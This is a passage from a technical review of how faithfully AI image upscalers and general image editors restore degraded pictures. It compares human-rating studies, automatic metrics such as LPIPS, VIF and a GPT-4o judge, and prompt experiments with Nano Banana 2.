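Errors in text are easier to score, since a word is either right or wrong. Lyapustin and colleagues filmed a scene that included number plates from the United States, China and Russia, QR codes, and printed and handwritten text. They shrank the footage to a quarter of its width and height, then had the upscalers enlarge it again. About 1,400 people compared pairs of small patches and picked the one with the more accurate details, rather than the more attractive one. The ten highest-rated models were all video upscalers, which can take real detail from neighbouring frames. In one example, Real-ESRGAN merged two characters into one.

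Diffusion upscalers have not solved the problem. *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) tested text-reading software on real photographs before and after restoration. The software was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of words it read that were correct) with recall (the share of the real words it read correctly). One reading program scored 74.5 on the sharp originals, 47.1 on the low-quality inputs, and between 27.3 and 42.5 on the outputs of eight existing upscalers. Only the researchers' own tool, TeReDiff, improved on the unrestored inputs, with a score of 49.4. A second reading program gave the same pattern.

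The upscaled pictures contained more areas that looked like text. After upscaling with FaithDiff, the program located 65 per cent of the text areas, up from 52 per cent in the input pictures, but its F1 score for reading the words fell from 47.1 to 41.6.

The same study used artificial damage at three levels. With the lightest damage, none of the eight existing upscalers made the text easier to read than it was in the untouched input. With the heaviest, four diffusion models did slightly better than the untouched input, the best scoring 15.6 against 12.5. Upscaling therefore compared less well with the untouched input when more of the text was still legible. This contradicts the paper's commentary, which attributes scores below the untouched input to heavy damage.

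Hu and colleagues used the same collection of real photographs and the same reading program, and got a more favourable overall result. They report precision and recall separately, so one can estimate how many correct and incorrect words the program read for every 100 words in the originals.

| Method | Correct words | Incorrect words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic (plain enlargement) | 22 | 10 | 33.5 |
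| Swin2SR | 31 | 17 | 41.5 |
| StableSR | 36 | 26 | 44.7 |
| PASD | 40 | 27 | 47.9 |
| SeeSR | 38 | 31 | 44.8 |
| SUPIR | 37 | 45 | 40.3 |

With SeeSR, the program produced about 16 more correct words and 21 more incorrect ones than with plain enlargement. This raises the F1 score. The result may be better for someone trying to guess what a blurred shop sign says, but it probably isn't for someone who will act on a number plate.

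The two studies disagree most about the unrestored pictures, which score 47.1 in one and 33.5 in the other. A likely reason is that Hu and colleagues discard any reading in which the program's confidence is 0.5 or lower, which should remove more readings from blurred text than from sharp text. If so, whether upscaling helps depends on a setting in the reading software.

Upscalers restore small text least accurately. In the smallest quarter of text areas, only 15 per cent of the words read from TeReDiff's output were correct, even though its developers designed it for text. Hu and colleagues also report a much larger test, in which a vision-language model read 271,226 pieces of text restored by PASD. They labelled 77 per cent as hallucinated, but this overstates how often PASD invented text, because the label covers every piece that the model did not read correctly, including those too blurred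 for it to read.

Researchers offer several explanations for why diffusion models do badly with text. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Diffusion Transformer for High-fidelity Text-Aware Image Restoration*, blame the models' lack of explicit linguistic knowledge. *TEXTS-Diff* (2026) attributes the problem to the scarcity of text in the training images. *Boosting Diffusion-Based Text Image Super-Resolution Model Towards Generalized Real-World Scenarios* (2025) cites the precision that writing requires, especially in Chinese, where a slightly wrong stroke can produce a different character.

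An experiment in *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* helps to separate these explanations. At the middle level of damage, TeReDiff scored 23.5 with no text prompt, 26.4 when prompted with its own reading of the words, and 33.3 when prompted with the true words. The originals scored 75.9. Lacking the correct words therefore explains only part of the failure. TeReDiff often could not draw the right words legibly even when its prompt contained them, though the prompt did not say where each word belonged.

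### Whole scenes

Most pictures contain far more than faces and text, and no program can check the rest the way a reading program checks text. In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) used human raters instead. They ran 20 models on each of 354 poor-quality pictures, producing 7,080 outputs. The models were 13 diffusion-based restorers, three GANs, two general image generators and two networks trained for pixel accuracy.

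Fifty-six raters judged every output on four scales. The detail scale ran from −3 (almost none restored) through 0 (about right) to +3 (chaotic, artificial detail), and the sharpness scale was similar. The semantics scale ran from 0 (an object was missing, unrecognisable or purely hallucinated) to 4 (it looked natural and fitted the input). The overall score, also from 0 to 4, measured how willing the rater was to accept the picture as a final result. When raters repeated a tenth of the work, their agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is a common minimum.

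Most detail scores in Yin and colleagues' study were between −2 and −1, so the usual fault was still too little detail, but some tools now also produce too much. The diffusion models and general generators sometimes added railings and lantern edges to street scenes, exaggerated the weave of fabric and coarsened skin. The GANs and the pixel-accuracy networks never produced too much detail. These data support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the central problem in restoration is shifting from too little detail to too much.

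The results depended heavily on the subject. Nearly all outputs showing animal fur or cartoons reached the acceptable overall score of 2, but most of those showing crowds, small faces, hands, feet or text did not. The supplement to *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration* separates the face results by size. The average semantics score fell from 2.71 for large faces to 1.39 for small ones with BSRGAN, a GAN, and from 2.71 to 2.22 with SeeSR. The score for HYPIR, a diffusion model, fell only from 3.14 to 2.89. HYPIR also had the best overall average, 2.78, compared with 1.55 for Real-ESRGAN. Four of the study's authors helped to develop HYPIR, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the ranking.

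Settings also affected the results. Raising DiffBIR's text guidance from 1 to 10 improved its overall score on aerial views from 1.80 to 2.40, but lowered it on hands and feet from 2.82 to 2.59 and on text from 2.39 to 2.17. Some newer tools let users control the amount of detail directly. *DetailScale-SR* (2026) tests one trained model at three detail levels without changing the part that does the restoring. A rate of invented detail for such a tool would mean little without the detail level at which it was measured.

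The detail scale does not directly measure invented detail. A neatly drawn wrong digit could score a perfect 0 because it adds no clutter. The semantics scale should catch more errors, but a plausible invention can still score well because the scale measures whether the result is natural and fits the input. Only 147 of the 354 pictures were artificially damaged copies of good ones. The other 207 were poor to begin with, so nobody could check their details against an original.

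### How far the results carry over

Artificial damage can make tools look worse than they are in ordinary use. Yin and colleagues found that Real-ESRGAN's standard settings for degrading images could make a picture unrecognisable to people, and they reduced the blur, noise and compression for their own test. A failure rate measured at the standard settings may be a poor guide to how often a tool fails when someone enlarges a decent holiday photograph.

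It is also hard to tell whether a tool failed because the damage was unfamiliar or because it was severe. PASD restored 23 per cent of text correctly when images were damaged with the settings used in its training, and 14 per cent with StableSR's settings. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. But all four upscalers they tested did best with PASD's settings, even TeReDiff, which has its own, so PASD's settings may just be milder.

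Test pictures that a tool has already seen in training can bias results in its favour. Stable Diffusion's training set is so large that it is hard to rule out that it contained the test photographs or near copies of them. Famous faces are a particular concern, because a tool trained on many pictures of a celebrity may restore that face from a blur too heavy for it to restore a stranger's. *Face2Scene* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that the choice of people matters. It compared its tool with a rival, S3Diff, retrained on the same data. The two performed similarly on artificially damaged pictures made from celebrity photographs, but differed clearly on real pictures with more varied people, poses and backgrounds.

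The originals can also be flawed. *Rethinking Image Evaluation in Super-Resolution* (Su, Rocafort and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers generally assume they are perfect without inspecting them. If an original is slightly out of focus, a tool that correctly restores the weave of a jacket will score worse than one that leaves it blurred.

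## Human ratings and the automatic measures tested against them

Researchers usually measure semantic fidelity, meaning whether the output still shows the same objects, people, text and structures as the original, by showing people the two images side by side and asking how much has changed. Face-recognition and text-reading software can't detect that an upscaler turned a stone wall into a hedge. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers also look for an automatic score that ranks outputs as people do.

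They measure the match with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the score and the raters rank the outputs identically, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Values in between are easier to interpret as a success rate. If the scores and the ratings both roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.54 means that they put two random outputs in the same order about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

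Three studies published between July 2025 and October 2026 tested automatic measures in this way, and each also proposed its own measure. Their findings on LPIPS, one of the most widely used scores in the field, differ sharply.

### GPT-4o as the rater

In *Hallucination Score*, Ren and colleagues showed GPT-4o the original image, the damaged input and the upscaled output together. They told it to look for added content that changes the meaning of the scene or looks jarringly wrong, such as a distorted face, and not to penalise blur or missing detail. GPT-4o returned a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) with a short explanation. It gave one PASD output a 1 because the model had replaced a portrait of a dog and a photograph of two people with other pictures.

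To compare these scores with human judgement, the researchers took one patch from near the centre of each of 92 photographs that had been damaged with Real-ESRGAN's software. They enlarged the patches with PASD, SeeSR and StableSR, and eleven people rated the 276 outputs from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the average human rating, higher than any existing measure they tried. The researchers warn that correlations from fewer than 500 images show trends rather than exact values.

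Ren and colleagues also argue that GPT-4o is within the range of human raters, because its scores were about as far from the average rating as those of individual people. This is weaker evidence than the correlation. A judge that gave every picture a 3 could pass the same test if most average ratings were near the middle, but its scores would be useless for telling outputs apart. GPT-4o's scores for 3,000 StableSR outputs barely changed over six runs, although consistent scores can still be wrong.

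The researchers then had GPT-4o score 12,000 outputs from four upscalers run on 3,000 damaged images, and compared the scores with standard metrics, none of which matched closely. The correlation was 0.25 for mean squared error, 0.22 for SSIM and 0.17 for LPIPS. For MUSIQ it was −0.23, so the outputs that MUSIQ rated as better looking tended to contain more hallucination by GPT-4o's judgement. The highest correlation, 0.35, came from comparing the internal features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which agrees only moderately with people, so a metric could match human judgement better or worse than they suggest.

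Part of the variation in scores came from the pictures. Different upscalers' scores on the same pictures had an average correlation of a little over 0.3, so a picture that caused hallucination in one upscaler was somewhat more likely to cause it in another.

### A yes-or-no question about meaning

Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, asked people a simpler question: "Does the high-level semantic fidelity change between the two images?" They were interested in the loss of small details that carry information, such as text or a QR code; damage to local structures, such as faces and buildings; and the replacement of a whole object, as when a man on a quad bike became a parakeet. They did not want to count redrawn grass or a different knit in a sweater, since viewers accept many versions of those. These distinctions were not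 in the question, so the results also depend on what the raters took "high-level semantic fidelity" to mean.

The originals came from KonIQ-10k, a collection of photographs of varied quality. The researchers shrank them to a quarter of their width and height, added different amounts of further damage, and restored them with five upscalers. Three were the diffusion models StableSR, SeeSR and PASD, and two were BSRGAN and a version of SwinIR, both trained as GANs. The researchers chose 723 outputs, between 141 and 148 from each upscaler, to give an even spread from very similar to very different, as measured by a vision network called PE-core. At least 12 people judged each output, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who repeatedly failed trap questions with obvious answers. An output's score is the share of people who said yes.

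Most scores were close to 0 or 1, even though the researchers had spread the pairs evenly by similarity. People therefore largely agreed about whether the meaning of a picture had changed.

The researchers kept a fifth of the pairs, about 145, for testing automatic measures. The best existing measure was VIF (visual information fidelity), a 2006 metric that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the output. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.81. DISTS, which is related to LPIPS and compares structure and texture separately, had a correlation of 0.79, and LPIPS itself had 0.77. SSIM and PSNR were lower, at 0.54 and 0.45.

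Most no-reference metrics scored close to zero against the human ratings, and CLIP-IQA reached only 0.14. This is expected, because these metrics don't compare the output with the original. In one example, SeeSR turned a bride into a rock, and a no-reference metric could still rate that output well if the rock looked clear.

Rocafort and colleagues also tried general vision networks, which turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They compared the embeddings of the original and the output by cosine similarity, as ArcFace scores do for faces. Without further training, four networks had correlations of 0.79 to 0.80 with the human scores. Training them on the other four-fifths of the human scores raised the correlations to between 0.83 and 0.84. With only about 145 test pairs, the lead of 0.03 over VIF could be chance. The lead is clearer on Pearson's correlation, which compares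 the actual values and not only their order. The best trained network reached 0.90 on that measure, and VIF reached 0.75.

### Questions drawn from both images

Ryou and colleagues designed VHA (VQA-based Hallucination Assessment, where VQA means visual question answering) to break a judgement about a whole picture into many small ones. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, lists visible features of the original, including the type of scene, objects, text, colours, edges and textures, and writes a question with a short answer for each, up to 18 in all. It does the same for the upscaled output. Questions from the original test whether its content survived, and questions from the output test whether the upscaler added anything.

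The model doesn't answer the questions in words. VHA instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the listed answer when it is shown each image, and also when it is shown no image at all:

s(image) = log p(answer, given the image) − log p(answer, given no image)

The logarithms are natural, and for answers of several tokens (words or parts of words) VHA averages them over the tokens. A positive s means that the image supports the answer. The forward score F covers the questions written from the original:

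F = average of [s(original) − s(output)], where a question counts as 0 unless s(original) > −2

The reverse score R covers the questions written from the output:

R = average of max(s(output) − s(original) − 0.5, 0), where a question counts as 0 unless s(output) > 0

The hallucination score is H = F + R, and higher means worse.

Suppose an upscaler has changed the last digit of a number plate from 8 to 3. From each image, the model generates the question "What is the last digit on the plate?", with the answer "8" for the original and "3" for the output. The probabilities below are invented.

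| Image shown to the model | Probability of "8" | Probability of "3" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Output | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the forward score, s(original) is log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, which is above −2, so the question counts. s(output) is log(0.05/0.10) = −0.69, so the difference is 2.89. For the reverse score, s(output) is log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08, which is above 0, so this question counts too. s(original) is log(0.02/0.10) = −1.61, so the difference is 3.69, and subtracting the margin of 0.5 leaves 3.19.

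If there are 18 questions in each direction and nothing else has changed, F is 2.89/18 = 0.16 and R is 3.19/18 = 0.18, so H is 0.34. Averaging gives the digit the same weight as each of the other 17 facts. On one set of test images, the average H of six upscalers ranged from 1.02 to 1.44, so an output whose only fault was a false number plate would score much better than a typical one.

The no-image probability cancels out in both subtractions, so it matters only for deciding which questions count. The forward threshold of −2 is lenient because it removes a question only if seeing the original cuts the listed answer's probability to less than about a seventh, which suggests that the model generated a wrong answer. The reverse threshold is stricter, and the reverse score's margin of 0.5 excludes any answer that is less than about 1.6 times as likely with the output as with the original. The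 forward score has no margin and includes negative differences, so if a sharp output makes some answers more probable than the original did, those gains can cancel real losses elsewhere in the picture.

To test VHA, Ryou and colleagues shrank 90 originals from the RealSR collection from 512 to 128 pixels across, then enlarged each with six generative upscalers, producing 540 outputs. Two hundred people each compared 54 outputs with the originals and rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), the reverse of GPT-4o's scale. Ryou and colleagues asked them to consider changes in meaning and visual attributes but to ignore differences only in sharpness or noise. Each output received about 20 ratings.

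VHA had a correlation of 0.62 with the average ratings, which corresponds to agreement on about 72 per cent of random pairs. When the researchers asked the same vision-language model for a rating from 1 to 5, the correlation was 0.50. Giving it Ren and colleagues' instructions instead raised this to 0.54. LPIPS had a correlation of 0.08, which corresponds to agreement on about 53 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

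Both directions of questioning contribute to VHA's result. The correlation with human ratings was 0.52 using the forward score alone and 0.47 using the reverse score alone. It was 0.54 using only questions about scenes, objects and text, and 0.20 using only questions about colours, edges and textures. This suggests that people's ratings depended mainly on changes of meaning, even though the instructions also mentioned visual attributes.

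VHA takes 101 seconds per pair of images on one graphics card, so the researchers trained a small network, VHA+, to predict VHA's scores directly from the two images in 17 milliseconds. They trained it on 40,000 originals and restorations of them by PiSA-SR, a diffusion upscaler, at several settings. VHA+ agreed with people slightly better than VHA did, at 0.66, possibly because a network trained on many noisy scores learns the trend without the noise.

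The settings chosen for both measures give the best or nearly the best results on the same 540 outputs, so these results may slightly overstate how well the measures work. For VHA the effect is small, because changing any one threshold within the range tested left the correlation between 0.59 and 0.62.

### Why LPIPS did well in one study and badly in another

LPIPS had a correlation of 0.77 with human judgement in the yes-or-no study and 0.08 in the VHA study. The table gives the correlations of several measures with human judgement and with GPT-4o's scores. A positive number means that the measure tended to give better scores to the outputs that people or GPT-4o judged more faithful.

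| Measure | GPT-4o scores (12,000 outputs) | Yes-or-no ratings (about 145 outputs) | Ratings from 1 to 5 (540 outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR or mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| SSIM | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| VIF | not tested | 0.81 | not tested |
| LPIPS | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| DISTS | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| DINO features | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| CLIP features | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

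PSNR and mean squared error share a row because they rank outputs in the same order. The studies did not all use the same versions of the DINO and CLIP networks. Even so, every measure in the table that two or more studies tested did far better with the yes-or-no ratings. The cause is therefore more likely to be the pictures or the ratings than a peculiarity of LPIPS.

Rocafort and colleagues varied the severity of the damage to their images, while Ryou and colleagues only shrank theirs, by the same factor each time. When severity varies, a badly damaged input will often lead to an output that differs from the original in both pixels and meaning, so almost any comparison with the original will help to predict the ratings. The studies also used different upscalers. In the yes-or-no study, BSRGAN and SwinIR turned heavily blurred inputs into vague shapes, and people often said that the meaning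 had changed. LPIPS penalises blur heavily, so it would also have scored these outputs poorly. The VHA study included only generative upscalers, whose outputs are nearly all sharp.

These two explanations are plausible but probably not enough. The 12,000 outputs that GPT-4o scored also came from inputs with varied damage, and Swin2SR, a regression network that produces blurry results, generated a quarter of them. LPIPS still had a correlation of only 0.17 with GPT-4o's scores.

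The selection of pairs could also matter. Pairs spread evenly from very similar to very different include more extreme cases than a set of ordinary outputs, and extreme cases raise correlations. For a rough estimate, suppose that ratings rise steadily with LPIPS, with a constant amount of random scatter, and that the correlation is 0.77. Halving the spread of LPIPS values would lower the correlation to about 0.52. To lower it to 0.08, the spread would have to shrink to about 7 per cent of its original size. Such a small spread seems unlikely for 540 outputs from six upscalers, so selection can probably explain only part of the gap.

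The wording of the question may also have affected the results. Ryou and colleagues told people to ignore sharpness, and Ren and colleagues told GPT-4o not to count blur as hallucination. LPIPS did badly in both cases. The yes-or-no question contained no such instruction, so someone who could no longer recognise an object in a blurred output could reasonably answer yes. This fits all three results, but blur can't fully explain them. A metric designed to detect blur had a correlation of only 0.29 with the yes-or-no scores, which would be surprisingly low if people had mostly been reacting to blur.

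Flawed originals may also weaken the agreement between LPIPS and people, since LPIPS penalises an output that improves on the original. In *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two upscaled images looked better, using the same seven upscalers and procedure on several collections of photographs. The correlation between LPIPS and people's preferences was 0.42 on DIV2K, 0.01 on RealSR and −0.14 on DRealSR. On two older collections of ratings, which covered earlier upscalers, it was 0.90 and 0.83. The researchers suggest that RealSR's originals are of relatively low quality and that DRealSR's large images make comparison harder.

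Poor originals are a weak explanation for why LPIPS did worse in the VHA study than on KonIQ-10k. The VHA study took its originals from RealSR, but its participants judged each output against its original, flaws included, whereas Su and colleagues asked about attractiveness. KonIQ-10k also contains photographs of uneven quality. Su and colleagues do show that a metric's correlation can change by half a point or more between collections, so a single figure for how well LPIPS matches people's judgments means little.

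All these explanations are conjecture, because the studies differ in several ways and none varied one factor at a time. An experiment could separate the effect of the question from that of the pictures by asking people the yes-or-no question about the 540 outputs from the VHA study and having people rate the other 723 on the five-point scale.

Only the yes-or-no study tested VIF, which had a correlation of 0.81 on about 145 pairs. LPIPS and DISTS did almost as well on those pairs but failed elsewhere, so there is little reason yet to trust VIF as a measure of invented detail on other pictures.

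### Which upscalers changed the most

GPT-4o gave a score of 1 or 2, meaning considerable or significant hallucination, to 19 per cent of Swin2SR's outputs, 25 per cent of StableSR's, 38 per cent of SeeSR's and 57 per cent of PASD's. The three diffusion models ranked in the same order on the RealSR and DRealSR photographs. Human raters in the yes-or-no study also found that StableSR mostly kept the meaning of the original and SeeSR less so, although SeeSR is newer and its outputs usually look better.

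Rocafort and colleagues blame SeeSR's reliance on words guessed from the damaged input. PASD's results are consistent with this, since it also relies on a caption and ran with stronger text guidance than SeeSR in *Hallucination Score* (9.0 against 5.5). But the three upscalers differ in other ways too, so the ranking alone can't show that text guidance is responsible.

VHA gives a less consistent ranking. On RealSR, StableSR ranks last of six generative upscalers, with a worse score than SeeSR (1.44 against 1.34). On DRealSR, it scores better than SeeSR (0.85 against 1.14). On VHA+, StableSR beats SeeSR on both sets. Most of the evidence therefore favours StableSR over SeeSR, but the choice of measure and photographs can reverse the order.

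The measures differ more on plain bicubic enlargement, which adds no learned detail. On RealSR, GPT-4o gave it an average of 4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.22 for StableSR. Its VHA score was 0.99, only slightly better than the 1.02 of VOSR, the best of the six generative upscalers. VHA counts lost information as hallucination, so an enlargement too blurred to read gets a worse score, whereas Ren and colleagues' instructions do not penalize blur.

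People who choose an upscaler by how its output looks might well pick one that changes the picture more. Yin and colleagues' raters gave PASD an average overall score of 2.38 out of 4, SeeSR 2.20 and StableSR 1.93. The order is reversed in GPT-4o's hallucination scores, though the pictures were different and the PASD model may have been too.

### Errors by the judges, and pictures without an original

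An AI judge can make mistakes. In VHA, one model writes the questions, answers them and checks the answers against both images. If it misreads an 8 in the original as a 3, and the upscaler has changed that 8 to a 3, the images will appear to agree and VHA won't count the error. The thresholds can't catch this because the model is confident about both images. The judge's mistakes matter more when developers use the scores to retrain upscalers, as all three groups have done.

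Human ratings are also limited, because someone comparing 54 pairs of pictures may not notice one altered digit in a street scene. An automatic measure that correctly detected the change would disagree with the rating, which would lower its correlation with human ratings. The correlation therefore shows how well a measure predicts what viewers notice, which is not always the same as what the upscaler changed.

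The scores also rate each picture as a whole, so they don't show where the hallucinations are. Ren and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and in December 2025 Kim and colleagues knew of no earlier image restoration benchmark that marked those locations. GPT-4o's explanations and VHA's individual questions give some indication of what changed, but neither outlines the false area.

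GPT-4o's scoring, the embedding comparisons, VHA and VHA+ all need the original image. This is their greatest practical limit, because someone enlarging an old family snapshot does not have it. Yin and colleagues came closest to doing without the original. They trained a network on 90 per cent of their rated outputs to predict the ratings from the output alone. On the remaining 10 per cent, its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' semantics scores and 0.66 with their overall scores. Six existing no-reference metrics had correlations of 0.16 to 0.41 with the overall scores.

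A network can do this because many semantic errors are visible in the output alone. A hand with fused fingers or a row of meaningless letters looks wrong whatever the original showed, and raters marked such errors down on the semantics scale. Most of the test pictures had no undamaged original, so the network could learn little from the raters' scores about false details that looked natural and fitted the input. It might flag a garbled number plate but would probably miss a wrong digit that was clearly drawn.

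## Prompt experiments: general image editors told to improve a picture

General image editors, such as Google's Nano Banana models and OpenAI's GPT Image models, take a picture and a written instruction (a prompt) and produce a new picture. Someone with a blurred photograph can use one instead of a specialist upscaler. The same model can repair a scratched portrait or put the sitter in a spacesuit, so the user has to specify how much to change, which a prompt like "Improve this photo" doesn't do.

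### Twelve prompts for one editor

In *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, Sun, Yin and Dong (2026) measured how much the prompt's wording matters. They wrote twelve prompts for Nano Banana 2 and ran each on 35 degraded pictures from Yin and colleagues' collection, including crowds, hands, text, old photographs and surveillance images. Six prompts were short (26 to 30 words) and six were longer (34 to 47). Three of each length contained a fidelity instruction, which tells the editor to preserve content, structure or identity.

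The table paraphrases the prompts. S means short, L long and F fidelity. The requests about faces applied only if the picture contained people.

| Prompt | Improvements requested | Faces | What to preserve | PSNR | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Less noise, blur and compression damage; sharpness, natural colours | Clear features, skin texture | – | 22.92 | 68.8 |
| S2 | Same repairs; clarity, colour fidelity | Facial detail, natural skin texture | – | 22.66 | 68.8 |
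| S3 | A clean, detailed photograph; sharpness, colours | Clear features, realistic skin tones | – | 21.98 | 70.4 |
| SF1 | Less noise and blur | Clearer faces | Content, scene structure, identity | 23.00 | 67.5 |
| SF2 | No degradation | Restored features | Visual fidelity, scene details, identity | 23.09 | 66.7 |
| SF3 | Clarity; less noise and compression damage | More facial detail | Structure, realism, consistent faces | 23.36 | 67.8 |
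| L1 | Same repairs as S1; sharpness, clarity, natural colours | Features, clear eyes, skin texture and tones | – | 22.91 | 69.3 |
| L2 | Same repairs; fine detail, sharpness, colour fidelity | Facial detail, eyes, hair texture, skin | – | 23.21 | 69.5 |
| L3 | General repair; clarity, texture, natural colours | Sharp structure, detailed eyes, skin texture | Natural appearance of people | 22.73 | 69.3 |
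| LF1 | Less noise, blur and compression damage | Clearer faces, skin texture | Scene structure, visual fidelity, identity | 23.28 | 67.4 |
| LF2 | Better quality | Restored features, skin detail | Content, scene structure, identity | 23.02 | 68.4 |
| LF3 | Clarity, less noise and blur, better colours | Refined facial detail | Content, identity, expression | 22.27 | 68.2 |

Sun and colleagues counted severe changes of content, such as an added object, a badly distorted shape or a scene that no longer made sense as the same scene. They tested each prompt on 35 pictures. The six prompts without a fidelity instruction averaged 2 severe changes each (5.7 per cent of outputs), and the six with one averaged 0.5 (1.4 per cent). Each group produced 210 outputs, so the comparison is between about 12 failures and about 3.

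Chance would produce a split this uneven about 3 per cent of the time if all 420 outputs were independent, but they were not, because every prompt ran on the same pictures. One difficult picture could fail under all six prompts that lacked a fidelity instruction, so two pictures could account for all 12 failures. The instruction probably does help, but the fourfold reduction is not a reliable estimate for other pictures.

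The SF prompts also request less detail than the S prompts, because the researchers kept the lengths similar and replaced words requesting detail with words about preservation. All three S prompts mention colour and skin, and none of the SF prompts mentions either. Part of the improvement may therefore come from requesting less detail rather than from the fidelity instruction.

### Scores with and without the original

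Adding a fidelity instruction raised the average PSNR of the output from 22.52 to 23.15 decibels with the short prompts, but lowered it slightly with the long prompts, from 22.95 to 22.86. These averages cover fewer pictures than the failure counts because PSNR is measured against a clean original, which several kinds of damaged picture in the collection lack. The statistics that Sun and colleagues report for their repeat runs imply that only 21 of the 35 pictures had one.

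The long prompts' result depends on LF3, which scored 22.27. The other two LF prompts average 23.15, the same as the SF group. LF3 is the only fidelity prompt with a request for better colours. A slight colour change across a whole picture alters every pixel, so it can lower PSNR more than an extra person in the background does. The seven prompts that mention colour average 22.67, and the five that don't average 23.15. Whether a prompt mentions colour fits the scores better than whether it includes a fidelity instruction, but this is only suggestive, because the pattern was found after the results were known and L2 is an exception.

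Of the twelve prompts, S3 scored best on all three no-reference metrics (MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA and a similar network called MANIQA) and worst on all three metrics that compare the output with the original (PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS). Fidelity instructions lowered the average MUSIQ score by 2.0 points for short prompts and 1.4 for long ones. A developer who tuned a prompt using only no-reference scores would tend to delete the fidelity instruction.

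Sun and colleagues recommend concise prompts with explicit fidelity instructions, but they compared Nano Banana 2 with specialist restorers using LF3, which had the second-lowest PSNR of the twelve prompts. Nano Banana 2 still had the best SSIM and LPIPS of the five models compared, and its PSNR was 22.54, close to PiSA-SR's leading 22.74. A different prompt might have put it ahead on all three metrics.

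### Repeated runs and viewers' preferences

Sun and colleagues also ran four of the prompts three times on every picture to check how much the output varies. They concluded that the editor is stable in most cases, based on Friedman tests, which rank the three runs for each picture and check whether one run tends to rank above the others. Only 2 of the 24 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one.

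This test can't show stability, because the three runs had identical set-ups and there was no reason to expect one to rank above another. If an editor restored every picture well once and badly twice, in random order, the test would usually find no difference between the runs, even though the editor was unreliable. A better measure of stability would be the typical difference between two runs on the same picture. Sun and colleagues do show repeated outputs from the same picture that differ in colour, scale and structure, mostly for difficult inputs.

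They then asked 20 people to rate restorations of 20 pictures from 0 to 5 for overall visual quality. Nano Banana 2 scored higher on average than the four specialist restorers. The participants seldom marked a picture down for shifted colours, a changed background or added texture. In one picture, Nano Banana 2 added a person who was not there, and its output still ranked second of five, scoring 2.8 against the winner's 3.05. The researchers accept that the ratings measure attractiveness more than fidelity, as one would expect from a question about overall quality.

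### Other editors and larger tests

Nano Banana Pro, which predates Nano Banana 2, did much worse against specialist models on pixel accuracy. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (Zuo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 14 tasks and 40 datasets, with one simple prompt per task. In upscaling on DIV2K, a standard set of photographs, its PSNR was 20.29 decibels, more than 4 below the best specialist, but it had the best score on NIQE, which measures naturalness without a reference image. In rain removal, it trailed the best specialist by 11 to 17 decibels.

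PSNR exaggerates how much a general image editor invents. Nano Banana Pro sometimes extended an upscaled picture beyond its original frame, which shifted everything inside it and so lowered PSNR sharply. The added border is invented detail, but most of the drop in PSNR would come from the shift. Unlike the editor, the specialist rain-removal models had also trained on thousands of similar rainy pictures.

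The examples are more informative than the scores. Zuo and colleagues found vivid blue skies in pictures of overcast scenes after haze removal, rearranged leaf veins after upscaling, and Chinese characters with wrong strokes or no meaning.

In *LL-Bench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) used human judges instead, which avoids the problem of displacement. They collected 2,469 degraded pictures covering 16 tasks and ran 10 large generative models and 21 conventional restoration models, though not every model on every task. This produced 28,919 outputs. Fifty-two raters with backgrounds in photography or computer vision ranked the outputs for each picture and marked each output as hallucinated or not. The researchers derived 152,020 pairwise preferences from the rankings. Agreement on the hallucination labels was 0.71 (Krippendorff's alpha).

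GPT-Image-2 ranked highest overall among the generative models, followed by Nano Banana Pro and the open model Hunyuan-Image-3.0. The generative models did best at removing weather and obstructions such as reflections, which requires filling in what lies behind them, and worst at correcting light and colour.

The model that raters liked best was not the one that hallucinated least. Conventional models hallucinated in about 4 per cent of outputs on average, and every generative model did so more often. Rates for the generative models ranged from 7.9 per cent for the original Nano Banana to roughly half of all outputs, or 12.8 times the conventional average, for an open model called BAGEL.

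Liu and colleagues sort the failures into three types:

- colour shifts, in which the tone or saturation departs from the input
- object hallucinations, in which small objects appear or disappear
- structural edits, in which the model moves, crops or extends the picture

The figure of 7.9 per cent may be too high for some purposes, because many definitions of invented detail would leave out the colour shifts and the cropping. It may also be too low, because the raters had no clean original and could miss false details that fitted the degraded input.

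Telling the models to preserve the picture did not prevent all failures. Liu and colleagues' prompts averaged 59 words and explicitly said to keep the original elements, yet even the most faithful editor failed in about one in 13 outputs. Sun and colleagues found a much lower rate, 1.4 per cent, but they counted only severe changes.

### More specific instructions for newer editors

*HarnessIR* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2.5 on real degraded pictures. One experiment gave Nano Banana 2 increasingly specific instructions for the same 200 pictures, all of which had a clean original. The short request was a sentence of the kind an ordinary user might type, and the detailed request was a paragraph. Both were the same for every picture with a given kind of damage. For the other instructions, a vision-language model inspected each picture and wrote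 a prompt about its content and damage.

An independent vision-language model then scored each output from 0 to 100 on how much degradation the editor had removed and how well it had preserved the content.

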